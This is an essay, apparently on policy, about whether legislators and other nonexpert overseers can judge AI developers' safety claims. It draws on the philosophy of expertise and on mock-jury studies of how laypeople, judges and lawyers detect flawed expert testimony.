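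Goldman suggests that track record may be the best evidence of the five. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. If a person keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the person has special knowledge without understanding how the predictions are made. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the person chose correctly from thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one drug that works.

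A legislative committee could record what each developer says its models cannot do and its safeguards will prevent, then check those claims a year later. It would first have to get claims specific enough to check, and "we take safety very seriously" is too vague. The record would be least useful for catastrophes, because they are rare. The committee would also have to interpret the results carefully. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who fits new brake pads. If they work well, the customer learns that the mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a year without a serious attack doesn't show that a safeguard stopped one, because perhaps nobody tried.

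### Anderson's tests of whom to trust

Goldman admits that jurors can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful, partly because the web has made such information easy to find. Anderson argues that anyone with a high-school education and an internet connection can judge whether a scientist is trustworthy, and that democracy doesn't require citizens to judge the science itself. The table lists some of the signs Anderson looks for in three tests of trustworthiness, with a question that would adapt each test to an AI developer.

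| Test | Signs | A question for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Training in the field, recent peer-reviewed research, recognition from others who work in it | Who ran this test, and what else have they published on the subject? |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past misconduct, selective use of data, misrepresenting opponents | Which tests did you run and leave out of the report? |
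| Responsiveness to criticism | Sharing data and methods, submitting to peer review, answering objections instead of repeating the claim | Who has disputed this result, and what did you change? |

A layperson who has found the trustworthy experts should then check whether those experts agree with each other, using surveys of the research literature, surveys of the experts, and statements by bodies such as national academies of science.

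Anderson tried this on climate change, using only sources that appear near the top of a web search. One petition against the consensus was said to have 31,072 signers. According to the Wikipedia article that Anderson consulted, only 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those 1,400, it found one active researcher. A reader who knows no climate science can see that these figures make the petition weak evidence against the consensus.

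It is less certain that people will apply the tests fairly. Anderson cites an experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which people judged whether a well-credentialed author was a trustworthy expert on climate change. When the author called the risk high, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values said yes, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author called the risk low, the second group trusted the author more than the first did. Legislators also have political values, and may judge an AI witness's expertise by whether they like the regulation that would follow from the testimony.

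The tests are also harder to use on AI developers than on climate scientists. Every developer has a conflict of interest, and any developer that announces a safety result on its own website before outside experts have seen the data fails the test of responsiveness. If they all fail, an overseer who follows Anderson will distrust them all and returns to general scepticism. The tests are more useful for comparing developers with each other, or for comparing different claims by the same developer. For example, if a company has let outsiders test its safeguards against hacking but not its evidence that a model is honest, its claim about the safeguards deserves more trust than its claim about honesty.

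Anderson counts a refusal to share data against a scientist only if the scientist has no good reason for it. A developer can often give one, such as that publishing the details of an attack would help attackers. A councillor can't easily judge that reason, but can ask whether the company will show the data in confidence to a reviewer the council chooses. The company would find it much harder to justify refusing that request.

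Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. This is reasonable for a citizen wondering what to believe about AI, but a legislature that waits is in effect deciding to keep the existing rules.

### Judging experts without sharing their skill

Anderson's citizen works alone with a search engine, and someone working that way can go badly wrong. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, defended his government's refusal to give pregnant women with HIV the drug AZT, which reduces the risk of passing the virus to the baby. He cited a "huge volume of scientific literature" on its dangers. Such literature did exist, and some of it was written by people with scientific credentials. But only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s argued that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, while hundreds argued the opposite. *Transmuted Expertise* (2011)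 discusses the case as a failure of social knowledge, because Mbeki could have judged the question without being a pharmacologist if he had known which papers people in the field took seriously.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science, call this kind of ability meta-expertise, meaning expertise used to judge other expertise. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish it from specialist knowledge, which they grade from "beer-mat knowledge", enough for a pub quiz, up to contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Interactional expertise ranks just below contributory expertise. It is fluency in the specialists' language, which someone can acquire through long contact with them without being able to do their work.

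Everyone has a little meta-expertise from dealing with salespeople and politicians. Collins and Evans do not rate this everyday kind very highly, and think people judge experts better after closer contact with them. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in England had good grounds for distrusting official assurances because they had spent years comparing them with what happened afterwards. People can also learn to judge a product well without being able to make it, which Collins and Evans call technical connoisseurship. A committee clerk who had read every risk report from every major developer for five years might have some of this connoisseurship. A council that questions AI companies for one day has no time to develop either kind of judgment.

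Buckmaster and Thomas (2025) apply the idea to legislators in *Follow the (Meta-) Experts*. They argue that parliaments need research staff who have mastered a subject well enough to judge who is credible in it and can explain it to a busy member. Such staff would know the field's main methods and hidden assumptions, what its experts agree on, and where any given expert fits in. They quote a former head of the Australian Parliamentary Library who wanted specialists able to cover "an acre or two at a depth of 100 feet", not a square foot at 5,000. A specialist like that in AI would know that an exam on network security is weak evidence of whether a model can guide an attacker, and would know whom to call with questions they couldn't answer themselves.

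Both authors work for the Australian Parliamentary Library, so by Goldman's fourth criterion they have an interest in this conclusion. But they acknowledge in a footnote that criteria such as experts' numbers, biases and track records are "of limited use" when experts have reached no consensus, real experts contradict one another and the facts are slow to emerge. They have COVID-19 in mind, but much of the argument about AI risk fits this description. They also quote the philosopher Jean Goodwin's worry that ordinary citizens will see the helpful intermediary as "yet another apparent egghead demanding their regard", and they grant that few people have studied what difference parliamentary research services make.

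### Can a skilled speaker fake the signs?

These writers hope that laypeople can often see when a technical answer dodges the question, contradicts an earlier answer or ignores a known objection. None of the writers expects a councillor to check the evidence behind the answer.

Anderson illustrates the last of these with an imaginary exchange. A denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist responds with a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind legs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats the claim, and a listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

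Anderson then imagines the denier saying instead that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. That is false, but it has the form of a reply, and Anderson accepts that a layperson couldn't fault it as an evasion. So anyone willing to say something specific and wrong can pass the test. Levy presses this objection hardest, expecting well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts also debate well. On technical subjects, laypeople would then be rewarding preparation, and AI developers have ample resources to prepare.

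Rogers and Norton found in *The Artful Dodger* (2011) that listeners can fail to notice when a speaker answers a similar question instead of the one asked, because they are focused on whether they like and trust the speaker. According to The Jury Expert, listeners do notice a blatant dodge, such as talking about healthcare in reply to a question about the war on terror. Listeners also preferred a fluent answer to the wrong question over a halting answer to the right one. If a company's honest engineers are the ones who hesitate, an overseer with this preference could do more harm than good.

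A made-up example shows how much preparation could matter. Suppose an overseer doubts every answer with a visible fault and no others, and that 8 of 20 inadequate answers and 4 of 80 good ones have such a fault. The overseer's d′ is then about 1.4. The company now coaches its witnesses until only 2 of the 20 inadequate answers have a visible fault, while the good answers stay the same. d′ falls to about 0.4, and the share of the overseer's doubts that are correct falls from two-thirds to one-third, even though the overseer is as attentive as before and applies the same test.

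Defenders of lay judgement can reply that some signs are harder to fake than others. A few days of rehearsal will make a witness fluent, but to seem responsive to a specific objection, the witness has to make a specific statement, such as "we retrained the model to try harder and the score hardly changed". The committee may be unable to tell whether this settles the matter, but the statement is now on the record, where a former employee can contradict it and an outside specialist can say whether it makes sense. Insisting on a specific answer therefore helps others catch a bad one, though the witness may still get away with it if nobody else has access to the evidence.

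Overseers can also protect themselves by treating signs such as contradictions as reasons to doubt an answer, without taking their absence as much reason to believe it. Levy's polished debater fools people who take a good performance as proof of knowledge, but is less likely to fool people who are only looking for faults. Any committee with a screen could also display the question during the answer. Rogers and Norton found that listeners caught more dodges when the question stayed visible.

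Levy also argues that the criteria fail in the disputes where people most need them. If checking track records or counting the experts on each side could easily settle a dispute, people would have settled it already, so in the disputes that remain, both sides have credentials and arguments, and each accuses the other of bias. He thinks people in those disputes use the criteria only to extend the trust they already have, relying on credentials from institutions they already believe in. This argument is persuasive about climate change, which people have debated for decades. It is less persuasive about something a developer told a committee last week, because people may not have tried the easy checks yet.

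The optimists are therefore partly right. Nonexperts can probably catch careless bad answers and push developers to make careful ones specific, but they can't do much by themselves about a specific answer that is false.

### Where the two positions part

Both sides agree that nonexperts can rarely check technical evidence directly and that some experts deserve more trust than others. They disagree on five points, most of which can be tested.

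1. **Whether laypeople notice flaws in content.** Brewer thought that jurors would spot only a small share even of logical errors. Anderson thinks some faults are plain to anyone who looks. If Brewer is right, people who hear flawed evidence should trust it about as much as people who hear a sound version.

2. **Whether opposition exposes the flaws.** Goldman's novice can get some evidence, though not conclusive evidence, from watching one expert answer another. Brewer's juror hears two equally qualified people contradict each other and is no wiser. A third possibility is that an opposing expert produces only general scepticism.

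3. **Whether time and discussion help.** A few days will not supply the years of training that Hardwig's layperson lacks. They might be enough to look up a witness's record or return to a question the witness avoided. Discussion could spread one member's useful knowledge through a group, or one confident member's mistake.

4. **Whether expert staff solve the problem or move it.** Buckmaster and Thomas think a good adviser narrows the gap between legislator and expert. Brewer objected that the legislator must then decide whether to believe the adviser. The objection has less force if the adviser has no stake in the answer and has worked with the committee for years, because the committee then has a record to go on.

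5. **Whether AI resembles the older cases.** Goldman and Anderson rely on rival experts, published research and long records, and for a model that a company has not released there may be none of these. Released models are a different matter. Large numbers of people use them, so a false claim about what a model will refuse to do may fail in public within days. Evidence from courts and climate science should therefore be a better guide to what overseers can do about released models than about the ones still inside the company.

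## Whether jurors notice flaws in expert evidence

Brewer expected jurors to miss most of the flaws in an expert's reasoning, but Anderson thinks anyone who looks can see some of them. Psychologists have tested this for about three decades with mock jury studies. In these simulated trials, some volunteers hear an expert describe sound research and others hear a flawed version. If both groups trust the expert equally, either nobody noticed the flaw or noticing it didn't affect their trust.

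### Credentials and complexity

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied what jurors rely on when expert testimony is hard to follow. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers made the testimony either complex or simple and the expert's credentials either strong or weaker. When the testimony was complex, strong credentials made the expert more persuasive. When it was simple, credentials had little effect, and jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

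This fits a standard theory of persuasion, which holds that people weigh an argument when they are able and motivated to, and otherwise rely on surface cues such as the speaker's credentials or confidence. Jurors may be motivated to weigh expert testimony, but complex testimony can leave them unable to. A developer with distinguished scientists can therefore benefit from using jargon, and asking for the same answer in plain words may help an overseer more than it seems to.

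However, Cooper and colleagues did not vary whether the testimony was sound. Jurors who judge testimony by its content may still be persuaded by unsound testimony.

Jurors may also notice that an expert is weak and still accept the expert's conclusions. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 psychology students watched a five-minute video of an expert predicting that a convicted murderer would be violent again. Students who saw a less knowledgeable version of the expert rated that expert's knowledge lower (36 out of 50, compared with 40). But they agreed with the prediction about as much as the others did, and they liked the less knowledgeable expert more. The four-point gap was small, so this was a weak test, but other experiments have also found that people's doubts about evidence don't affect their verdicts.

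### Three planted flaws

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) planted specific flaws in an expert's research. Their mock jurors, all eligible for real jury service, considered a case about a hostile work environment. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, chosen at random, and then met a female interviewer who did not know which they had seen. The other versions each had one flaw:

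| Flaw | In the expert's experiment | In a developer's test of whether its model helps novices carry out cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing control group | Every man saw sexualised advertisements, so there was nobody to compare them with. | The company reports how novices did with the model, but not how they would have done without it. |
| Confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result | One woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualised advertisements, and another interviewed the rest. | Novices without the model get twice as long, which hides some of the help the model gives. |
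| Experimenter bias | The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen. | The staff who grade the attempts know which novices had the model. |

Of the three flaws, only the missing control group led jurors to rate the expert and the evidence lower than in the sound version. None of the flaws changed the verdict.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found the same pattern with a different trial. They had 223 adults in southern California read a 16-page summary of a child sexual abuse case. The defence expert described an experiment on 200 ten-year-olds that tested whether suggestive questions distort children's memories. Jurors again rated the research lower when it lacked a control group, but not reliably when it had a confound or experimenter bias. The flaws again did not change their verdicts.

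The researchers also checked whether jurors had taken in the relevant facts. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% correctly reported that the interviewer had known the study's purpose and expected findings. Of those who read the version with a confound, 86% correctly reported that only one group of children had answered questions about minor details. Most jurors knew the fact that made the study unreliable but did not treat it as a reason for doubt. An overseer could likewise read and remember that a company's graders knew which novices had used the model, and see nothing wrong.

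Jurors may still have noticed the harder flaws to some extent. Their ratings of the two versions with these flaws did not differ significantly from their ratings of either the sound version or the version with no control group. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, and even the missing control group had a small effect.

Jurors don't always notice a missing control group either. In an earlier experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only jurors who enjoy hard thinking (those high in "need for cognition") gave the flawed study less credit. This mixed result is roughly what one would expect from the general public. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

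In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Margaret Bull Kovera, who ran many of these experiments, reports that jurors also did badly with psychological tests that gave unreliable scores and with research that had poor construct validity, meaning that it did not measure what the expert said it measured. Construct validity matters a great deal for risk disclosures. A developer that cites a multiple-choice exam as evidence that its model cannot guide an attacker has made this kind of mistake. Anyone could see the mismatch in the text, but the jury research suggests that many people will miss it.

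The most recent evidence is more encouraging about one simple flaw, a small sample. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) recruited about 180 laypeople and 180 people with doctorates. Participants read short criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study that cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. The study had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. Laypeople's average confidence, out of 100, was 68 in the large studies and 53 in the small ones in one experiment, and 65 and 54 in the other. The gap was wider among people with doctorates, whose averages were 70 and 43 in one experiment and 73 and 50 in the other.

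Other signs of quality meant less to laypeople. People with doctorates trusted replications, which repeat an earlier study, and meta-analyses, which combine many studies, more than a single original study. Laypeople did not, even though everyone had to pass a test on a glossary of these terms before continuing. Neither group clearly trusted preregistered studies more, meaning those whose plans were publicly recorded before the research began. That may be reasonable, since a vague plan offers little protection against bias.

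None of these features clearly affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was. People who had just rated a ten-person study as weak gave it about as much weight in judging guilt as a thousand-person study. The equivalent for an overseer would be criticising a developer's evidence at the hearing and then voting as though it were good.

### What real juries do with experts

Jurors in real trials often say that scientific and statistical evidence is hard. *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) describes interviews after two trials that support this. Jurors in an asbestos case had misunderstood some of the evidence about how the lung disease asbestosis develops. In a case that depended on toxicology and epidemiology, the jury's discussion did not show a full understanding of the evidence, though the defence lawyers' presentation and the judge's instructions may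 have contributed.

Jurors seem more capable in a study of real trials. Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues followed 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses, and videotaped the juries' deliberations. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, about five per trial. According to Hans, only 5.8% of the questions concerned the expert's credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others probed the basis for the expert's conclusions. In the deliberations, jurors considered credentials but also argued about whether the experts were right. The jurors who best understood the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

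These jurors clearly considered more than which expert had the better degree. But jurors can ask about causation without realizing that a study cannot establish it, and the recordings cannot show how many flaws every juror missed.

The sociologist Richard Lempert reviewed 13 complex trials in which scholars or journalists had examined how well the jury coped. The cases involved subjects such as trade secrets, polluted groundwater and junk bonds. Lempert judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. He thought juries could often decide sensibly without fully understanding the science, as in the trade secrets case, where the chemistry seemed to mystify jurors but they did not need to understand it to reach a fair verdict.

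In one asbestos trial, several people with different degrees of asbestosis sued together. Their expert testified that asbestosis gets progressively worse. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies from person to person, and the jury awarded damages on the mistaken assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The jurors had heard nothing that would have shown them the expert's answer was incomplete, and a committee that hears only from the developer is in the same position.

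### The DNA experiment and aids for jurors

In an experiment much closer to a real trial than most, Hans and colleagues recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and formed them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a one-hour video of a bank robbery trial and then deliberated. The main evidence was that two hairs from the hood of the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it, and unrelated people can too.

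As a false lead, the researchers had the defendant mention a half-brother who lived nearby and had the same father but a different mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts pointed out that having a different mother ruled him out as a source of the hairs. The jurors worked this out for themselves, and after deliberation 90% rejected the idea that the hairs could have come from such a half-brother. Somebody brought him up in all but three of the juries, usually to dismiss him.

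Jurors found it harder to notice a bad argument from the prosecutor. The FBI's expert estimated that six other men in the area would match the hairs, while the defence expert put the number at 57. The defence expert's figure was higher because it included men whose mitochondrial DNA differed from the sample at a single point. The test cannot exclude these men, because some people carry more than one version of their mitochondrial DNA. The prosecutor replied that this was irrelevant because the defendant did not carry more than one version. But the dispute was over how many other men the test would fail to exclude, and the defendant's own DNA does not affect that number.

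On a questionnaire after deliberation, about two-thirds of jurors correctly rejected the prosecutor's argument. That is only moderately impressive, since guessing true or false would be right half the time. In the recorded discussions, several jurors accepted the argument, and one said it "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". The jurors did well at applying a simple rule that both experts had explained, but worse when a lawyer gave a specific, relevant-sounding reply that was wrong, which is the kind of answer a well-prepared developer would give.

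Jurors also made mistakes with the statistics. The FBI's expert said that 99.98% of white men would not match, and some jurors accepted the prosecutor's claim that this left only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. But if six other local men match, the hairs alone make the defendant one of seven candidates. Other jurors agreed with the defence that the DNA was worthless because somebody else could have left the hairs. According to *Science in the Jury Box*, errors that favoured the defence were more common, so these jurors were more inclined to undervalue the statistics than to overvalue them.

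A quarter of the jurors saw a flaw in sound evidence. They thought the samples had likely been contaminated, although neither side had offered evidence or argument for that.

The same experiment tested four aids, as the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) describes. Ten juries had no aids, and the other fifty had various combinations of these:

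| Aid | How jurors used it | Effect on understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking notes | 88% took notes | No gain |
| Asking the experts questions through the judge | 22% of those allowed to ask did so | No gain |
| A checklist of the issues in the DNA evidence | 85% reviewed it while deliberating | Some gain |
| A notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist | 92% said it helped them remember and understand the case | Some gain |

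The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks, because jurors with aids did not do significantly better than jurors in the ten juries without any. In other comparisons, jurors with a checklist or a notebook did better than all the jurors who lacked that aid, some of whom had other aids. Jurors with a notebook, or with all four aids, also did better than those who could only take notes. Jurors who used the checklist or notebook did better than those who had it and ignored it, but more diligent jurors might have done better anyway. Hans points out that note-taking and asking questions have often helped in other research, and a one-hour trial with two experts may have been too short for them to matter.

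The checklist is still worth copying. It listed questions about the evidence in order, starting with whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's, and noted which answer to each would make the DNA analysis useless to jurors. A similar list for AI might begin with whether the company tested the same model that it plans to release, and note that if it didn't, even excellent results might not apply. This could help with the problem McAuliff and Duckworth found, where jurors knew the damaging fact but did not see its significance. This is a guess, though, because the Delaware study measured how well jurors understood the evidence, not whether the checklist helped them detect flawed research.

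Whoever writes such a list can also influence the result. A US judicial agency produced a video tutorial for jurors in patent trials, and a small study found that it greatly increased their knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that it leaned towards the patent office's point of view. An AI developer would probably be willing to give a city council a tutorial on AI safety, which could favour the developer's view in the same way.

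### Why real juries look better than mock ones

Field studies and experiments mostly measure different things. Researchers studying real trials usually have no independent way to know the right verdict, so they ask whether the verdict was reasonable or whether the judge would have reached the same one. A jury can pass either test without noticing a serious flaw in the expert evidence, because the rest of the evidence may point to the right verdict.

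The best-known argument for trusting juries is that judges usually agree with them. In a classic study, judges agreed with the jury in 78% of both criminal and civil trials, and later research found agreement about as high in complex cases as in simple ones. If judges and juries were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, 78% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But they hear the same witnesses, so they may well be misled together, and then their agreement, like that of Goldman's experts, is little evidence that they are right. If judges miss the same flaws in research as jurors do, the two could agree as often in complex trials as in simple ones while both being wrong more often.

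Experiments have the opposite weakness. The researchers know which evidence is flawed, but they leave out much of what might help jurors to notice. McAuliff and Duckworth's participants read a summary alone and never discussed it. A real juror might hear days of testimony and then spend hours talking with people who know different things. (Reading does have one advantage over listening to a witness, which is that people can go back and check.)

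Discussion sometimes helps. In the Delaware experiment, it improved jurors' understanding of the DNA evidence, especially among those with less education. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, found a less reliable benefit. They divided 192 students into 32 juries and gave them a case about PCBs and cancer. One side's expert presented a well-designed study of rats, and the other's presented a rat study that had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The two experts had similar credentials and pay, and the side with the well-designed study varied from jury to jury.

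Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger study supported. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly as many juries must have sided with the weaker study as with the stronger one. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual verdicts, which on average clearly favored the stronger study both before and after discussion. Discussion made individual jurors more accurate only if a lawyer had already pointed out the weaker study's flaws. When no lawyer had done so, jurors with a low need for cognition seemed to become slightly less accurate.

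Juries were more likely to reach the right verdict if members who already favoured the better study spent more of their time discussing surface cues, such as the experts' credentials and fees. Those arguments seem to have persuaded jurors who were unmoved by talk of control groups. A committee member who has spotted a real flaw may therefore have to persuade the others with an argument that is easier to grasp.

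### Judges and lawyers

If jurors miss flaws because they lack education or experience with experts, judges should do much better. US law relies on judges being able to spot such flaws. From the 1920s, many courts admitted scientific evidence if experts in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess the quality of the science themselves before letting a jury hear it. They were to consider whether the theory was falsifiable (whether a test could in principle show it to be wrong), the method's error rate, peer review and general acceptance. The justices thought judges could do this, and expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and jury instructions to limit the damage if bad science got through.

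Judges are poorly equipped to act as gatekeepers for expert evidence. In the survey by Gatowski and colleagues, only 5% of state judges clearly understood falsifiability, and they did about as badly on error rates. Most still supported their gatekeeping role. In another survey of judges in three states, nearly 80% said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges a fact pattern from a harassment case and tested them on the same kinds of flaw that jurors had trouble with. Each judge read one version of the expert's study and said whether they would admit it. If we treat a refusal to admit the study as a doubt, we can calculate d′ for each flaw from the percentages McAuliff and Duckworth give.

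| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | Judges who would exclude it | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 17% | 83% (false alarms) | |
| Missing control group | 11% | 89% (hits) | 0.3 |
| Confound | 17% | 83% (hits) | 0 |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | 76% (hits) | −0.2 |

The differences between versions were no larger than chance could explain, so the judges showed no sign of telling the sound study from the flawed ones. The exclusion rates for the flawed studies, 76% to 89%, would look excellent on their own, but the rate for the sound study was 83%. Some judges may have had other reasons to exclude the testimony, such as doubts about its relevance, so the 83% may not be purely a mistake about science. Those reasons would not explain, however, why judges were at least as willing to admit a study with experimenter bias as a sound one.

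Lawyers did no better on the same materials. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, regardless of the study's quality, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. This is partly tactical, since lawyers have good reason to attack an opponent's expert even when the study is sound. But a legislator who attacks every company witness equally hard likewise doesn't help colleagues tell which answers are bad.

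Training in research methods seems to help more than general education or authority. Advanced law students were much worse at evaluating statistics and research methods than advanced graduate students in psychology, and one study found that these skills did not improve during law school. Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology. In Wiechert and colleagues' experiments, people with doctorates were better than laypeople at telling strong studies from weak ones, but this made no clear difference to their view of the suspect's guilt.

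People with training can also use their skills selectively. Law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views. In a study of climate change, the more scientifically literate participants were more biased in evaluating the evidence. A legislator who learns what a confound is may find confounds mainly in the research of companies they already distrust.

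### Which flaws laypeople catch

Few of the experiments on laypeople report hits and false alarms separately, because most asked for ratings on a scale. Where the average ratings and their margins of error are available, dividing the gap between the averages by the spread in people's ratings still gives a rough d′. By this method, comparing ratings of studies of 10 people with ratings of studies of 1,000 in Wiechert and colleagues' two experiments gives a d′ of about 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other for laypeople, and about 1.2 in both for people with doctorates. Each person's rating is an average over two or three cases, so d′ for a single answer would be lower. Where a flaw makes no difference to the ratings, d′ is close to zero.

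| Flaw | What laypeople did | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict with a simple fact that the experts have explained | 90% rejected the half-brother as the source of the hairs | Many hits; false-alarm rate unknown |
| Very small sample | Trusted it less in both experiments | d′ roughly 0.5 to 0.8 |
| No control group | Marked it down in two experiments, but only some jurors did in another | Small |
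| Confound or experimenter bias | Most took in the fact but did not reliably trust the research less | Close to zero |
| A test that measures the wrong thing or gives unreliable scores | Mostly gave it as much weight as a good test | Close to zero |
| No replication | Trusted it as much as a replicated result | Close to zero |

Laypeople do best when they can see the problem without knowing anything about research methods. For example, they can tell that ten is a small number and that a man with a different mother is outside the maternal line. They do badly when they have to know why an ordinary-looking detail matters.

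Jurors' false alarms tend to come from general worries about what might have gone wrong, such as a laboratory mix-up, or from treating uncertain evidence as worthless. The second error could hurt a company that openly reports a 2% failure rate, because some listeners will conclude that its safeguard does not work at all.

The councillor who asked about water utilities would therefore have a reasonable chance of doubting the developer who said "no chance" after ten failed attempts. The councillor would be less likely to doubt the developer who cited the multiple-choice exam, especially if the exam had thousands of questions.

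## Whether cross-examination and opposing experts expose weak answers

A councillor who accepts a multiple-choice exam as proof that a model cannot guide an attacker may only need someone to explain why it isn't. Courts rely on opponents to explain such mistakes. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected opposing lawyers and experts to expose bad science that judges had admitted as evidence.

Economists have a theory of why opposing experts should expose weak answers. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) cites a 1986 model by Milgrom and Roberts in which even an unsophisticated listener makes a fully informed decision, as long as the two sides want sufficiently different outcomes. A fact that hurts one side helps the other, so one of them always has a reason to reveal it. If a developer left out a contractor's damaging result, its opponent would bring it up.

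An opponent can expose a weak answer only if they know about the relevant result and the listener can see why it matters. The listener must also end up doubting the flawed answer more than a sound one, because an opponent who makes every answer look dubious produces only general scepticism.

### What an opposing expert does to jurors

In 2008, Margaret Kovera and a master's student tested whether opposing experts help people spot flawed research. Members of the public read a trial transcript in which a defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. One group read no reply from the prosecution, another read standard opposing testimony from a prosecution expert, and a third read testimony in which the prosecution expert specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

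The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony. They convicted more often whenever a prosecution expert appeared, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. If the opposing expert had made jurors more sensitive, the third group would have lost trust only in the flawed research.

According to USLAW's *Not So Expert Testimony*, jurors who hear two similarly qualified experts contradict each other conclude that the field has no consensus, and so rely less on the evidence. They may also come to see both experts as hired guns. A lawyer who can find one dissenter can therefore weaken the testimony of an expert whose view is shared by nearly everyone else in the field. If outside researchers warn a legislature about an AI model, its developer could use the same tactic, and would need only one credible expert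 to say that the research is disputed.

Opposing experts have done slightly better in other research, where they helped jurors a little in noticing one simple flaw, a missing control group, but did not help them notice a confound.

### Which flaws cross-examination helps jurors see

In cross-examination, a lawyer tries to get the opposing side's expert to admit a damaging fact. An admission ought to be more convincing than a rival expert's accusation, and it leaves no disagreement for the jury to settle.

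Chorn and Kovera (2019) tested how much such admissions help, in experiments that Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises. A psychologist testified about an intelligence test. In one version, the test was highly reliable (it gave consistent scores) and blind (the psychologist did not know what result to expect). In another, it was equally reliable but not blind, so the psychologist's expectation could have influenced the result. In a third, it was blind but less reliable.

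For some of the 192 mock jurors, the cross-examination covered these issues, and the psychologist answered frankly. In the nonblind version, she admitted that the test could be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. The questioning still did not help jurors judge the test's validity or reliability. Chorn and Kovera acknowledged that a different cross-examination might have worked, but they found it hard to say what else a lawyer could have added.

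In two earlier studies, cross-examination did help jurors notice that a control group was missing. It has not helped jurors notice that a test measured the wrong thing. So cross-examination has mostly worked on the flaw that jurors were already most likely to notice. The councillor's multiple-choice exam also measures the wrong thing, and this research gives little reason to think that a few pointed questions to the developer would help the councillor notice.

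The questioner also has to notice the flaw. When 95 lawyers read about the same psychologist, they rated the evidence lower when the test was less reliable, but not when the testing was nonblind. A lawyer who sees nothing wrong with nonblind testing won't ask about it. Legislators are usually less prepared than lawyers when they question AI developers, unless someone who knows the field has written their questions.

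Cross-examination can make jurors trust an expert less. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) ran a simulated trial with jurors at a county courthouse. Jurors found a forensic dentist less credible when a lawyer questioned him about how subjective his interpretations were and whether he had seen irrelevant information that might have biased him. They may have been responding to weaknesses in his work, or they may have become more sceptical of any expert questioned this way. Only a comparison with an expert who had worked carefully could show which explanation is right.

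One small experiment does suggest that cross-examination can make jurors more sensitive to the quality of an expert's testimony. Jessica Salerno and Michelle McCauley had 55 college students listen to a civil trial with one good expert and one poor one, and half the students also heard both experts cross-examined. Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) reports that cross-examination affected students' judgments by changing how they rated the poor expert, and that their ratings of the good expert did not account for the effect. Discussion also moved students towards the better expert, especially those with a low need for cognition, and more so if they had heard no cross-examination. That suggests discussion can partly substitute for a good questioner, but the experiment is too small to settle the matter. The larger experiment, in which 32 student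 juries considered two rat studies, found nearly the opposite, that discussion helped individual jurors only after a lawyer had pointed out the weaker study's flaws.

### Making experts pay for false answers

The jury experiments tested only whether jurors noticed flaws in research that every expert described honestly. Boudreau and McCubbins instead studied experts who could lie.

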